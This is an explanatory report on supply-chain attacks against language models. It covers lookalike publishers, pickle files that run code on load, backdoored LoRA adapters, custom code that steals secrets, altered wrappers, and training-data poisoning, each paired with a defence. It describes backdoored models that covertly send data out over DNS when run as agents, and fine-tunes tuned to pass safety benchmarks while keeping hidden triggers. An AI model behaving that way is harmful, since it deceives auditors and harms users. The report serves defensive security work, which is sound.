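# Attacks on language-model supply chains and the defences that match each stage

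## The model supply chain and the four stages of attack

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Most organisations that use one did not build it. Some download a model that somebody else trained, perhaps add a third-party component, convert the result to a smaller format and run it on their own or rented machines. Others pay a provider for access to a model whose files they never see. The model supply chain consists of the data, code, weights, adapters, conversions and services through which a model reaches its user. An attack on the supply chain alters something in it before the model reaches the user, so that the user installs the harmful change along with the model.

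A language model inherits the supply-chain problems of ordinary software. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured a typical stack of 48 open-source AI projects and found that it depends on 11,508 further packages, for a total of about 392 million lines of code. They also note that in February 2024 researchers found roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, that ran an attacker's code on any machine that loaded them.

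Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and prompt templates, from trained artifacts, such as the model itself. Ordinary software contains no trained artifacts. A competent person can work out what a script does by reading it, but a trained artifact's behaviour is encoded in numbers set during training, and inspection alone does not reveal it.

### One model from training data to running service

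Suppose that an insurer wants to sort claims with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model is a file of about 1 GB containing about half a billion weights, the numbers that it learned in training and that determine its outputs.

The chain starts when the developer collects a very large body of text and trains a model on it, adjusting the weights in small steps until the model predicts the text well. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples, here instructions paired with good answers. The developer selects the data and controls both rounds of training, but not what strangers wrote on the web pages it collected. The insurer controls nothing at this point and usually cannot see the documents.

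Once the developer publishes the weights, anybody can carry on from there, and the published model becomes the base model for the next party. That party may fine-tune all the weights and publish a complete new copy, in which case it controls every number in the copy. More often it publishes a LoRA adapter (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation), a small file of weight changes that specialises the base model for some task. Where the base model has a matrix of weights W, the adapter supplies two thin matrices A and B, and the combined model computes with

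W + (α/r) · BA

where r, the rank, is the width of the thin matrices and α is a constant that sets the strength of the change. The saving is large. A square matrix with a thousand rows holds a million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it holds 32,000. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) gives the sizes for a demonstration attack on this same Qwen model: the adapter has 8.8 million weights, 1.75% of the model, in a file of about 35 MB, and training it took some six minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The user can load such an adapter next to the base model or merge it, which means adding the product BA into W for good. After a merge there is no separate file left to examine.

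The adapter's author controls only the adapter. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes an attacker who cannot change the base weights, alter the software in which the buyer runs the model, or insert text into the buyer's prompts. It notes that anyone can verify the base weights by hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file). The user combines the adapter with the base model and the software. In *Unreal Thinking* (2026), the attacker advertises the adapter as an upgrade, say for reasoning in a specialist domain, and the user attaches it at home with no reliable way to check its provenance (who made it, from what and by which steps). A platform can take down an adapter after a complaint, but copies continue to circulate through mirrors and direct sharing. Cesarano and Monperrus add that an adapter depends on the particular base model it was trained for,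 and that no standard tool records or enforces this dependence.

Suppose next that the insurer's machines are short of memory, so it looks for a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the file to roughly a quarter of its size and changes every weight slightly through rounding. Whoever ran the conversion controls the resulting file, and that is often someone other than the developer or the insurer. An attacker can also exploit the rounding itself. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) cites research on models that appear benign at full precision and behave differently once someone quantizes them.

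Finally, a host runs the model and controls the serving software, the tools the model may call and the template that wraps each user's message before the model receives it. The insurer can host the model itself or rent access through an outside provider's interface. If it rents, the provider is the host and, as Cesarano and Monperrus note, can replace the model on its own initiative.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations*, sort the people in the supply chain into contributors, consumers, administrators and users. One organisation can hold several of these roles: the insurer consumes other people's files, administers its own application, and employs the staff who use it. Batzolis and colleagues use the term "governance handoffs" for the points where responsibility passes from one party to the next. Data engineers hand over to model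 developers, developers to distributors, and finally the provider to the deployer. The deployer, here the insurer, then becomes answerable for human oversight, logging and disclosure to users, but typically cannot see the choices that others made upstream.

### Backdoors and the two rates that describe them

Much of what an attacker might want from this chain takes the form of a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular condition, called the trigger, is met. The trigger can be a word, a topic, a date, or a fact about the deployment, such as internet access. In the insurer's case, an adapter might sort claims correctly for months but approve any claim that contains a certain harmless-looking phrase.

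An ordinary acceptance test will not catch this, because the test claims do not contain the phrase. *Token-Level Generalization* lists stealth among the attacker's aims and defines it as performance indistinguishable from a benign adapter's on the task's standard measures. The other aims are reliability, meaning that the trigger nearly always works, and using few poisoned training examples. In the paper's threat model, the defender has the weights of the adapter and the base model, knows the claimed task, can try any input, and may have a clean adapter for comparison, but does not know the trigger.

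The usual measure of a backdoor's reliability is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which it produces the attacker's chosen output. A backdoor that works on 190 of 200 triggered prompts has a rate of 95%. Only someone who knows the trigger can compute this rate. Researchers who planted the backdoor know the trigger but a buyer doesn't, so a published rate measures how well the attack works and not how easily a buyer would discover it.

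Defences also produce errors, above all false positives. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a check wrongly flags, and even a low rate can overwhelm a reviewer. If a collection of 1,000 adapters contains ten malicious ones, a scanner that catches all ten with a false positive rate of 5% will also flag about 50 of the 990 harmless ones, so about five in six flags will be false alarms.

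### The four stages and a rule for placing an attack

The division used here sorts attacks by what a defender would have to check.

The source stage covers attacks on what goes into a model or ships with it: the publisher's identity, the training data, the code and the templates. Tampering with the training data is called data poisoning. Defenders at this stage can sometimes use a membership probe, a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. The weights stage covers attacks that change a model's parameters, directly or through an added or merged component. For adapters, the defence is an adapter gate, a set of checks that an adapter must pass before anyone loads or merges it.

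Attacks at the behaviour stage cause harm that shows only in what the running model does, often only under certain conditions. Attacks at the verification stage target the evidence used to check a model: signatures, benchmarks, fingerprints, or an audit of a different copy. One defence at this stage is re-derivation, which means repeating a conversion from its recorded inputs and checking that the resulting file is identical.

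These definitions overlap, since an attacker who edits weights generally does so to produce some behaviour. The rule for settling overlaps is a short series of questions.

1. Does the attack work by making a check give a false pass? If so, it belongs to verification.
2. If not, could any honest party find the harm by examining files that it holds, without running the model? If nobody could, the attack belongs to behaviour.
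3. If somebody could, what did the attacker alter? Altered parameters put the attack in the weights stage, and anything else puts it in the source stage.

Verification comes first because a false pass can make every other check ineffective. The label alone is not enough to act on, so each attack also needs a note of where the attacker's change enters and where a given defender can first observe it. The entry point identifies the party that could have prevented the attack. The point of first observation determines where a check has to run and depends on the defender's access. These two points are often far apart. Batzolis and colleagues observe that poisoned data and subverted training are already embedded in the weights by the time a model reaches distribution. No supply-chain attack enters at the behaviour stage, because somebody has already changed data, code or parameters by then.

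An attacker can poison documents by planting pages on the web in the hope that a developer will train on them. The change enters at the source, and the developer, who holds the documents, could find it there, so the attack belongs to the source stage. The insurer holds only the finished weights, so it will first observe the attack in the model's behaviour, if it ever does. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, argue that "poisoned" means little until one names the object, which may be training data, a library of documents that the system consults while answering, a tool description, a benchmark or a monitoring log. Planting the same page in a reference library would leave the weights unchanged.

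An edited checkpoint, meaning a saved file of weights that an attacker has altered, is a simpler case. RAND's *Model Manipulation* lists the ways an attacker can alter one: a compromised supplier, an insider, stolen credentials, or a tampered build or packaging process. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an entry in the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's (OWASP) widely used list of security risks, cites PoisonGPT, whose makers changed a model's parameters directly and got it past Hugging Face's safety features. The attack enters at the weights stage and is classified there. A defender with a trusted copy can also detect it at that stage, because the file is presented as the original and any difference shows that it was changed. Without a trusted copy, the defender can detect the attack only once the model gives a wrong answer.

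*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes a model that misbehaves only when it runs as an agent, meaning it can take actions through other software. It then covertly sends data out through DNS, the internet's address-lookup system. Victims get the model from a public hub, where it looks like a popular fine-tune. File scanners and safer file formats don't stop this attack, because they guard against code that executes when a model loads, and this model has no such code. Comparing it with the base model does not help much either, since a fine-tune is supposed to differ from its base. The change enters through the weights, but the attack belongs to the behaviour stage. A tester who only chats with the model will miss the attack, which can't be observed until someone attaches tools and watches the network.

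The last example is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for scoring models, that the model has already seen. If the questions were in the training data, the score partly measures memory. The change enters at the source but corrupts the evidence, so it belongs to verification. It comes to light when the model does worse on a private test. There may be no attacker. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat benchmark contamination as something an adversary can cause, but they also warn that models may memorise public test sets and so look more robust than they are.

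OWASP describes a worse, deliberate version in which an attacker strips the safety features from a popular open model, tunes it to score highly on safety benchmarks and leaves in a few narrowly targeted triggers. This is best recorded as two attacks made through the same fine-tuning, one on the evidence of safety and one on the model's behaviour.

The boundary between the weights stage and the behaviour stage is uncertain because it depends on whether an honest party could find a backdoor by inspecting the weights. *Model-as-a-Trojan* holds that a conditional policy in the weights looks like any other capability until the trigger appears. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang are less absolute. They list backdoor scanning among the defences but say that it remains difficult when the trigger is a meaning rather than a particular string of text. If inspection improves, some attacks will move from the behaviour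 stage to the weights stage, so it is useful to record the date of each classification, and it may not be worth debating at length how to classify a single malicious adapter.

### Other published divisions

The four stages are a working division, not an established standard. Several published taxonomies cover the same material, and most divide it more finely.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025) divides supply-chain threats into four groups with 22 threat types: artifact and format vulnerabilities, model manipulation and tampering, dependency and distribution compromise, and operational and runtime threats. (The last group is described as having five types but lists six.) Cisco separates harmful files, such as a booby-trapped archive, from compromised channels, such as a package whose name imitates a trusted one, while the source stage includes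 both. Cisco's division is more useful for assigning work to a security team, because different tools catch the two. However, it puts poisoned training data and poisoned weights in the same group, although they need very different checks.

Cisco's runtime group also differs from the behaviour stage. It includes the operational consequences of a compromise, such as code execution and privilege escalation, as well as model theft, which harms the model's owner more than its user. None of the 22 types covers manipulated benchmarks. The closest types are tampering with manifests and with telemetry, although the wider Cisco framework lists detection evasion as a technique of supply-chain compromise.

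Batzolis and colleagues divide the supply chain much more finely, into 32 stages across four layers: data, model, distribution and application. They start a new stage wherever there is a material change in who has access, what is exposed, or how people gain access. They separate supervised fine-tuning from alignment (training on human preferences) because a data curator can corrupt the example answers used in fine-tuning, while a preference evaluator can corrupt the rankings used in alignment. The four-stage division merges both into its source stage. Its weights stage includes quantization, pruning and merging, which Batzolis and colleagues group under a separate heading, and its verification stage combines signing, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) and bills of materials.

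Merging the stages into four mainly loses information about who is responsible for an attack. Batzolis and colleagues distinguish outside adversaries, insiders, intermediaries such as model hubs and library maintainers, and end users. The four stages don't make these distinctions, which is another reason to record the entry point. The finer model has 53 units, including its additional operational and governance categories. Batzolis and colleagues concede that it takes more mental effort to use and suggest adopting it in steps. They derived the stage boundaries from the literature and describe their principle as a guiding heuristic, so having more stages does not make the model a more exact measurement.

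The survey by Hashemi Natanzi and Tang uses eight stages: data collection, pretraining, alignment after training, packaging and supply chain, retrieval and memory, prompting, tool use, and deployment. Half of these concern a model already in use, so the survey can cover prompt injection, in which a model follows text it reads during its work as an instruction. This report's four stages include prompt injection only when the text came with the model, as a template does. The survey also codes each attack by the attacker's capability, the mechanism, the security objective and the layer of defence, and it matches defences to each of its seven attacker models. It does not treat attack names as mutually exclusive. Recording both where an attack enters and where it is first observed, as this report does, is a much simpler version of the same idea.

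OWASP's 2025 entry puts nearly everything under one heading, including matters that are hardly attacks, such as outdated components, licence terms and a supplier's privacy policy. A neighbouring entry covers poisoning in detail. OWASP (2026) released a new edition on 3 August 2026 that keeps the two entries separate. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, supply chain moved from third place to fourth and includes failures of trust in artifacts, while data and model poisoning moved from fourth to fifth and now includes the subversion of fine-tuning. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the same order. The drop is poor evidence that such attacks have become rarer. Three-quarters of the ranking's weight comes from a vote among practitioners and one quarter from 7,714 recorded incidents, and supply chain fell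 because excessive agency, the risk from models with too much power to act, rose from sixth to third.

Separating supply-chain risk from poisoning is somewhat inconvenient when deciding whether to admit a model. A buyer who downloads a poisoned model faces both risks in one file and needs to know which check to run on it.

| Stage | Typical attack | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Lookalike publisher, poisoned training documents, harmful bundled code or template | Check identity and provenance, examine the data or use membership probes, scan bundled files |
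| Weights | Edited checkpoint, malicious adapter or merge | Compare with a trusted copy, inspect the weights, apply an adapter gate |
| Behaviour | Backdoor that a word, date or access to tools activates | Test under deployment conditions, monitor the running model, limit its permissions |
| Verification | Memorised benchmark, misleading signature, audit of a different copy | Use private tests, re-derive conversions, match the deployed file to the tested one |

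## Checking the publisher, the training data and the bundled files

A buyer can do most source-stage checks before running the model, and they take little effort compared with testing its behaviour. Suppose the insurer has found a third-party fine-tune of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct whose publisher promises good results on insurance claims. Before running it, the insurer should confirm who published it, fix the exact version, inspect the files and any code, read the templates and settings, and then examine what the publisher says about the training data. These checks come first because some model files execute code as soon as a program loads them.

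### The publisher and the exact version

Hugging Face gives each model an address made up of an account name and a model name, and many users treat the address as proof of who made the model. An attacker can exploit this by registering an account name that closely resembles a trusted one. The makers of PoisonGPT uploaded their altered model under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the research group that trained the original.

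An attacker can also wait for a trusted name to become free. If a publisher deletes or renames its account and the hub lets someone else register the old name, every program that fetches the model by its old address will get the new owner's files. This happens even when users enter the address exactly as the documentation recommends.

The insurer should therefore start from the developer's own website or paper and follow its link to the hub, instead of searching the hub for a familiar name. A high download count can't replace this check. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes a sentiment classifier, lxyuan/distilbert-student, that has more than 655,000 downloads even though a security scanner has flagged it because its file could run code on loading. For the Qwen base model, a link from Alibaba's site would confirm the publisher. A fine-tune by an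 unknown hobbyist may have no source outside the hub to check against, in which case the insurer should record the publisher's identity as unknown.

Confirming the publisher once is not enough, because the files behind an address can change. A program that fetches a model normally gets the latest version, so if an attacker takes over the publisher's account next month, the insurer's next automatic download will bring in the attacker's files. The hub keeps a history of versions, each with its own hash, and a program can download a particular version by specifying its hash, which is called pinning. Hugging Face's documentation recommends pinning, as Nguyen and colleagues note, but nothing enforces it. Pinning also keeps any flaws in the version the insurer checked, so somebody has to decide when to move to a newer one and repeat the checks.

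The software around the model needs pinning too. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack on YOLO, a widely used image-recognition package, in which the attackers altered the package's code for downloading and loading models so that it ran cryptocurrency-mining malware. Downloading the correct model would not have protected users.

### Files that run code when a program loads them

Many models still come as pickle files, Python's general-purpose format for saving objects. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding them, and those instructions can call any function on the machine. An attacker can therefore make the file run a program when someone loads it, before anyone has typed a prompt.

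The safetensors format removes this danger. A safetensors file contains a short header, which lists the names and shapes of the weight arrays, followed by the weights. The loader reads the file without executing anything in it. The format does not protect against a backdoor in the weights or malicious content in the repository's other files.

Scanning pickle files is a weaker defence than refusing them. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which specially built pickle files got past current scanners. They also cite an attack that runs code through a configuration file without changing the model file. If a model exists only as a pickle, the insurer can convert it to safetensors on an isolated machine and discard the original.

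Few developers seem to take such precautions. Nguyen and colleagues examined Python programs on GitHub that refer to any of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged. They found 553 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that would let its flaw take effect. In 272 of these, the loading function offered no protective option, and in 261 the developer had left such an option out or switched it off. The other 20 involved unsafe operations in models for Keras and TensorFlow, two machine-learning libraries. They found no check of the model's hash or provenance in any of the recurring code patterns. Some programs tested a condition before loading, but only to choose between models or to see whether a copy was already on the disk.

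The counts probably overstate the danger somewhat. Omitting an option is harmless where the library chooses the safe setting by default, as PyTorch has done since version 2.6. A flagged model is also not necessarily malicious. The one with the most references was a tiny test model belonging to Hugging Face. Nguyen and colleagues note that not every instance is exploitable. But they also found no hash checks at all, which neither safe defaults nor harmless flagged models can explain.

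### Custom code that captures private data

A model with an unusual design may need code that the loading library does not contain, so its publisher ships Python files along with the weights. The user has to permit these files explicitly, through a setting called trust_remote_code in Hugging Face's Transformers library. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) surveyed the 60 most-liked large text-generation models on Hugging Face and found that nearly half require this permission. They also cite a study of developers' discussions in which many users thought the setting only gave access to metadata.

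Li and colleagues then showed that such code could steal secrets from an organisation that fine-tunes a model on a machine with no outside connection. While the victim trains the model on private records, the attacker's code looks for strings that resemble secrets, such as passwords for online services or social security numbers. It trains the model to repeat each secret in answer to a query that the attacker can work out later. It also keeps this extra training out of the loss, the running measure of error that engineers watch for problems. After training, the attacker collects the secrets by querying the victim's public service, and uses a check code included with each secret to tell real ones from those the model made up.

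In tests on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, the attack recovered 98.4% of the planted secrets from a programming dataset, 99.1% from emails and 100% from medical questions. The secrets were synthetic and made up about 0.37% of the text. Performance on the main task fell by less than 3%. The recovery rate dropped sharply when secrets made up more than about 0.67% of the text. The evidence covers only this model, because the paper's table leaves the results for three others blank.

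Four scanners raised no alert, though one of them, ModelScan, examines weight files rather than the code that contained the attack. Li and colleagues also had Google's Gemini 3 Pro review the code 20 times, and none of the reviews raised the possibility of a backdoor. They noted oddities but attributed them to unconventional engineering or redundant data maintenance. A file that defines a model's architecture has no ordinary reason to store training examples and replay them, so a human reviewer who asks for a reason for every unusual part would have stopped at this code, even without recognising the attack.

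The safest option is to refuse custom code and use the library's own implementation of the architecture, which exists for Qwen2.5 and most other popular models. If the model can't run without custom code, somebody has to read that code and pin its version. Removing passwords and personal identifiers from the fine-tuning data limits what any such attack can take. Li and colleagues also tried differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single example leaves much trace in the model. This reduced the recovery rate to zero, but they argue the noise can also stop the model from learning its new task.

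### Templates, settings and what a signature covers

The chat template, which wraps each user's message, is a short program that usually sits in a settings file few people open. An attacker can alter it to add a hidden instruction to every conversation, or only to those that contain a certain word, without changing the weights. The insurer can compare the fine-tune's template line by line with the one Alibaba ships and ask the publisher to explain any difference.

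The wrapper, the code that builds the prompt and processes the model's reply before the user sees it, needs the same checks. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (August 2026), Arif, Lou and Zheng built a wrapper that altered replies only when it contained a hidden marker and a separate metadata file contained matching values. They tested it on 15 models, using harmless additions to the replies, such as a banner or a disclaimer. A scanner that examines one file at a time is unlikely to detect this combination.

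In the five deployments of the main test, the addition appeared in 91% to 100% of cases when there was no defence. It still appeared in 75% to 82% of cases when Arif and colleagues assumed a common arrangement, in which the publisher signs the weights and software packages but not the wrapper and metadata. This modest fall should not count as protection, because a signature on the weights cannot change what an unsigned wrapper does. Arif and colleagues attribute rates below 100% to how the output was rendered, parsed and filtered.

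If the signature covers the whole bundle, including the wrapper and metadata, and the host verifies it when running the model, any change to the wrapper after signing makes verification fail. Arif and colleagues argue this from how signatures work and did not measure it. The argument is sound as long as the attacker does not control the signature. Their attack is also limited in practice because the attacker must find a way to put a secret key in the environment where the model runs. A simpler malicious wrapper needs no key but is easier for a scanner to find.

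They also propose a check for hosts whose wrappers change after release. Before the wrapper acts, the software computes the wrapper's hash, compares it with a trusted value and falls back to a neutral output if the two differ. It then logs which wrapper handled each reply. These steps added less than 0.5% to response time. The check fails if the trusted value came from a malicious wrapper.

Ordinary signing has the same limit. To sign a file, a publisher computes its hash and applies a private key to it, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, links the signature to an online identity and records it in a public log, so the publisher does not have to guard a key for years. In either case, a valid signature shows who signed which bytes, but not that the model is benign. A malicious publisher can sign a backdoored model, and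 so can an honest one who unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

In the scenario that Arif and colleagues describe, the attacker takes a genuine model, adds an altered wrapper and uploads the bundle again. The attacker could also sign the whole bundle, so the insurer is safe only if it insists on a signature from the publisher it meant to use. To do that, it needs to have established the publisher's identity first. An unsigned hash from the same page as the file shows only that the download arrived intact, because anyone able to replace the file could have replaced the hash too.

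| Item | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors file | Loading the weights runs no code | Whether the weights hold a backdoor, and what the other files do |
| Hash | The file is identical to the one from which somebody computed the hash | Who made the file, and whether the original was sound |
| Digital signature | A particular key or identity signed these exact bytes | Whether the signer is trustworthy or mistaken, and anything outside the signed bundle |
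| Bill of materials | Which components the supplier declares | Whether the list is true and complete |

A signature on an original model does not carry over to a quantized copy, which consists of different bytes.

### Bills of materials and the spread of flagged models

A bill of materials for a model would list its base model, datasets, adapters and software libraries, ideally with versions and hashes. It does not prevent attacks by itself, but when someone finds a flaw in a component, it helps organisations identify whether they used it. Software developers have long had tools that connect such lists to public warnings. Nguyen and colleagues describe the equivalent for AI models as still in its infancy, especially for recording security and provenance.

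Their study, from October 2026, suggests how far a flawed model can spread in the meantime. Of the 16,977 flagged models, 3,757 appeared in the code of public GitHub projects, across 5,040 repositories in total. Some of those repositories also produced software packages, 185 in all, mostly container images, which bundle an application with everything it needs to run. On Hugging Face, 1,239 hosted applications referred to a flagged model, and 136 of the flagged models had served as the base for 419 fine-tuned models. The real reach is probably greater, since people also use models in private code and through configuration files, which this kind of search doesn't cover.

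The sentiment classifier with 655,000 downloads shows how one model can spread along all these routes. It appeared in 449 repositories and 82 hosted applications, and other people had fine-tuned it into 24 new models. Only four of the 24 had switched to safetensors. The other 20 kept the older file format, and most of those had never been scanned.

This makes it hard to tell how often a flaw passes from parent to child. Only 43 of the 419 descendants had their own flag, and most of the others may have been clean or may never have been checked. The rate also depends on the type of flaw. Republishing a fine-tune in safetensors removes the danger of code that runs on loading, but a backdoor in the parent's weights may well survive. The insurer should therefore trace its fine-tune back through each declared base model and check every ancestor's record. Not all publishers declare the base model,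 and a missing declaration is a reason for caution.

### Claims about the training data

By this point the insurer knows what files it has, but not what data the model was trained on. The publisher may describe that data in general terms, but even a developer who has the documents would struggle to find a few poisoned ones.

The best-known evidence on how few poisoned documents an attack needs comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, so attacks on larger models, which train on more data, would need far more poisoned documents. To test this, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion,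 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models got about 20 tokens (pieces of words) of training text per weight, a common rule for efficient training. The other 36, all from the two smallest sizes, got half or double that amount.

Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. A poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger and ended in gibberish. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* gives the trigger as the word SUDO. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured the perplexity of the model's output (how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

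The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model, which has 13 billion weights. That model had seen over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the extra data made no visible difference to the attack.

Reviewers are unlikely to find the poison by reading samples. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if the average document has 1,000 tokens. A reviewer who reads 10,000 of them at random has about a 1% chance of seeing even one of the 250 poisoned documents.

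Souly and colleagues also resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, even though they varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

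The study has clear limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and not a very useful one to an attacker. The pretraining experiments stopped at 13 billion weights. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and in the German experiment further training on clean text gradually weakened it. There seems to be no direct replication so far, but later work has taken up several of the open questions. (*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) concerns a separate one: how much a given share of corrupted text worsens a model's performance on clean text.)

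Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely an attacker would be to get text into a training set by posting comments on other people's web pages. They simulated the process on stored pages to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4% of the pages had a comment section, 72% of the planted comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of those passed developers' quality filters. At these rates, about 0.13% of the pages an attacker tried would add a planted comment to the training set. To place 250 documents, the attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, of which about 6,500 would accept comments. That is a lot of work by hand but not for an automated program. The researchers also considered advertisements, but these were useless for the purpose because their content never reached the extracted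 text.

It is less clear whether the poison survives later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights and turned each into an agent that types commands on a computer. The poisoned documents taught the model to download and run an attacker's program when it met a trigger. All the training after the first stage was clean. The largest model issued the harmful command on 92.7% of prompts when poison made up 0.1% of the original data and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name. This measure is generous because it counts a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%.

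These results do not show that 250 documents are enough to cause more harmful behaviour. A poison rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number to 2,500, still ten times what Souly and colleagues needed, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The number needed evidently depends on the behaviour and on what happens to the model afterwards, so 250 is not a general threshold above which attacks succeed or below which models are safe.

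The two follow-ups also had opposite results on model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. Graf and colleagues trained models to prefer one company over another, and found that larger models kept less of the effect after fine-tuning, falling from about 40% at 65 million weights to under 15% at 709 million. This may be because ordinary fine-tuning is more likely to disturb a general preference than a rule about one rare situation. Nobody has tested that explanation, and neither study went beyond 4 billion weights, so the results don't establish whether very large models are safer or more exposed.

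Hu and colleagues found that documents stating the harmful rule in plain prose, like a routine technical note, worked much better than imitation conversations in which an assistant obeyed it. With the file-path trigger, the success rates were 92.7% for plain prose and 3.2% for conversations. This is their most awkward finding for reviewers of training data, because plain prose is also harder to filter. The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on standard tests, so a good benchmark score is not evidence of clean data.

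The insurer can still usefully ask which web collections the developer used, how it treated comments and anonymous pages, and whether it has kept an exact copy of the data. A copy lets somebody search for a trigger once it becomes known. A membership probe can help a party without access to the data, but it also requires a suspect text. The developer's answers are worth recording even though the insurer cannot verify most of them. They will not rule out a few hundred poisoned documents, so testing the model and limiting what it may do are still needed to address the remaining risk.

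The insurer is in a better position when it buys a dataset and fine-tunes a model itself, because it can read the examples, but it might not recognise the bad ones. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

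Their explanation is that the poisoned lists alone don't show whether the name or the task accounts for the hidden trait, and a model trained only on them tends to associate the trait with the task. The clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the cause. The effect does not depend on number lists or a shared parent model. It also appeared when Clarke and colleagues used old-fashioned bird names to make a model adopt a nineteenth-century manner.

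A buyer can test a purchased dataset by training a small model and looking for odd behaviour, but the training has to use the full mixture of purchased data and the buyer's own. In these experiments, the poisoned data would have passed if tested alone, and the backdoor would have appeared only after the buyer combined it with good data. Removing names, tags and other marks that distinguish the purchased examples from the buyer's own may also be an easy precaution, since the effect disappeared when Clarke and colleagues removed the name from the poisoned lists. This will not help if the distinguishing mark is subtler, such as a style of writing.

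## Testing whether suspect data were used in training

Suppose a security researcher releases a collection of poisoned posts from insurance forums. An insurer wonders whether its Qwen fine-tune was trained on them, but the model's publisher denies it. The insurer can test the denial with a membership probe, which compares how well the model predicts the suspect posts with how well it predicts similar posts that were not in its training data.

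### The steps of a membership probe

The insurer compares the candidates, which are the texts that may have been used in training, with a set of controls. A control should resemble the candidates in subject, style, length and date, but the publisher must not have trained on it. Good controls are hard to find. Posts written after the model's release are certainly unused, but they mention newer events and products, and this difference can look like evidence of training. Posts from the same months in a members-only part of the forum would be better, if the forum's owner will share them.

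The insurer then scores every text. The simplest score is the loss, which is the model's average surprise at each token. For a text x with T tokens,

L(x; model) = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, and the sum runs over all T tokens. A low loss means that the model predicted the text well, so a lower score is a stronger sign of membership.

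The trouble with the plain loss is that some texts are easy for any model. A standard exclusion clause will have a low loss whether or not the publisher trained on it. The usual remedy is to subtract the loss under a reference model that has not trained on the candidates:

L(x; model) − L(x; reference)

The score is the model's loss minus the reference's loss, so a negative score means that the model predicts the text better than the reference does. A more negative score is a stronger sign that the text was in the training data. If the exclusion clause has a loss of 1.2 under both models, it scores 0. A rambling forum post with a loss of 2.6 under the fine-tune and 3.1 under the reference scores −0.5, so it is more suspicious despite its higher loss. For a fine-tune, the natural reference is the base model, here Alibaba's original Qwen.

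A negative score alone is weak evidence, because training on any insurance text tends to improve the prediction of all insurance text. The insurer therefore uses the controls to set its threshold. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, it picks a cut-off that only one control in a thousand passes, and flags the candidates that also pass it. This takes many controls. With 10,000, the cut-off depends on the ten most suspicious, and 200 are too few to set such a strict threshold.

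The insurer also needs the detection rate, the share of used texts that the probe catches. Researchers can measure this because they train the models themselves. The insurer could do something similar by fine-tuning its own copy of Qwen on half of a collection of forum posts and running the probe on both halves. Many papers also report the AUC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen used text as more likely to have been used than a randomly chosen unused one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but a probe with a respectable AUC can still catch very few used texts at a strict threshold.

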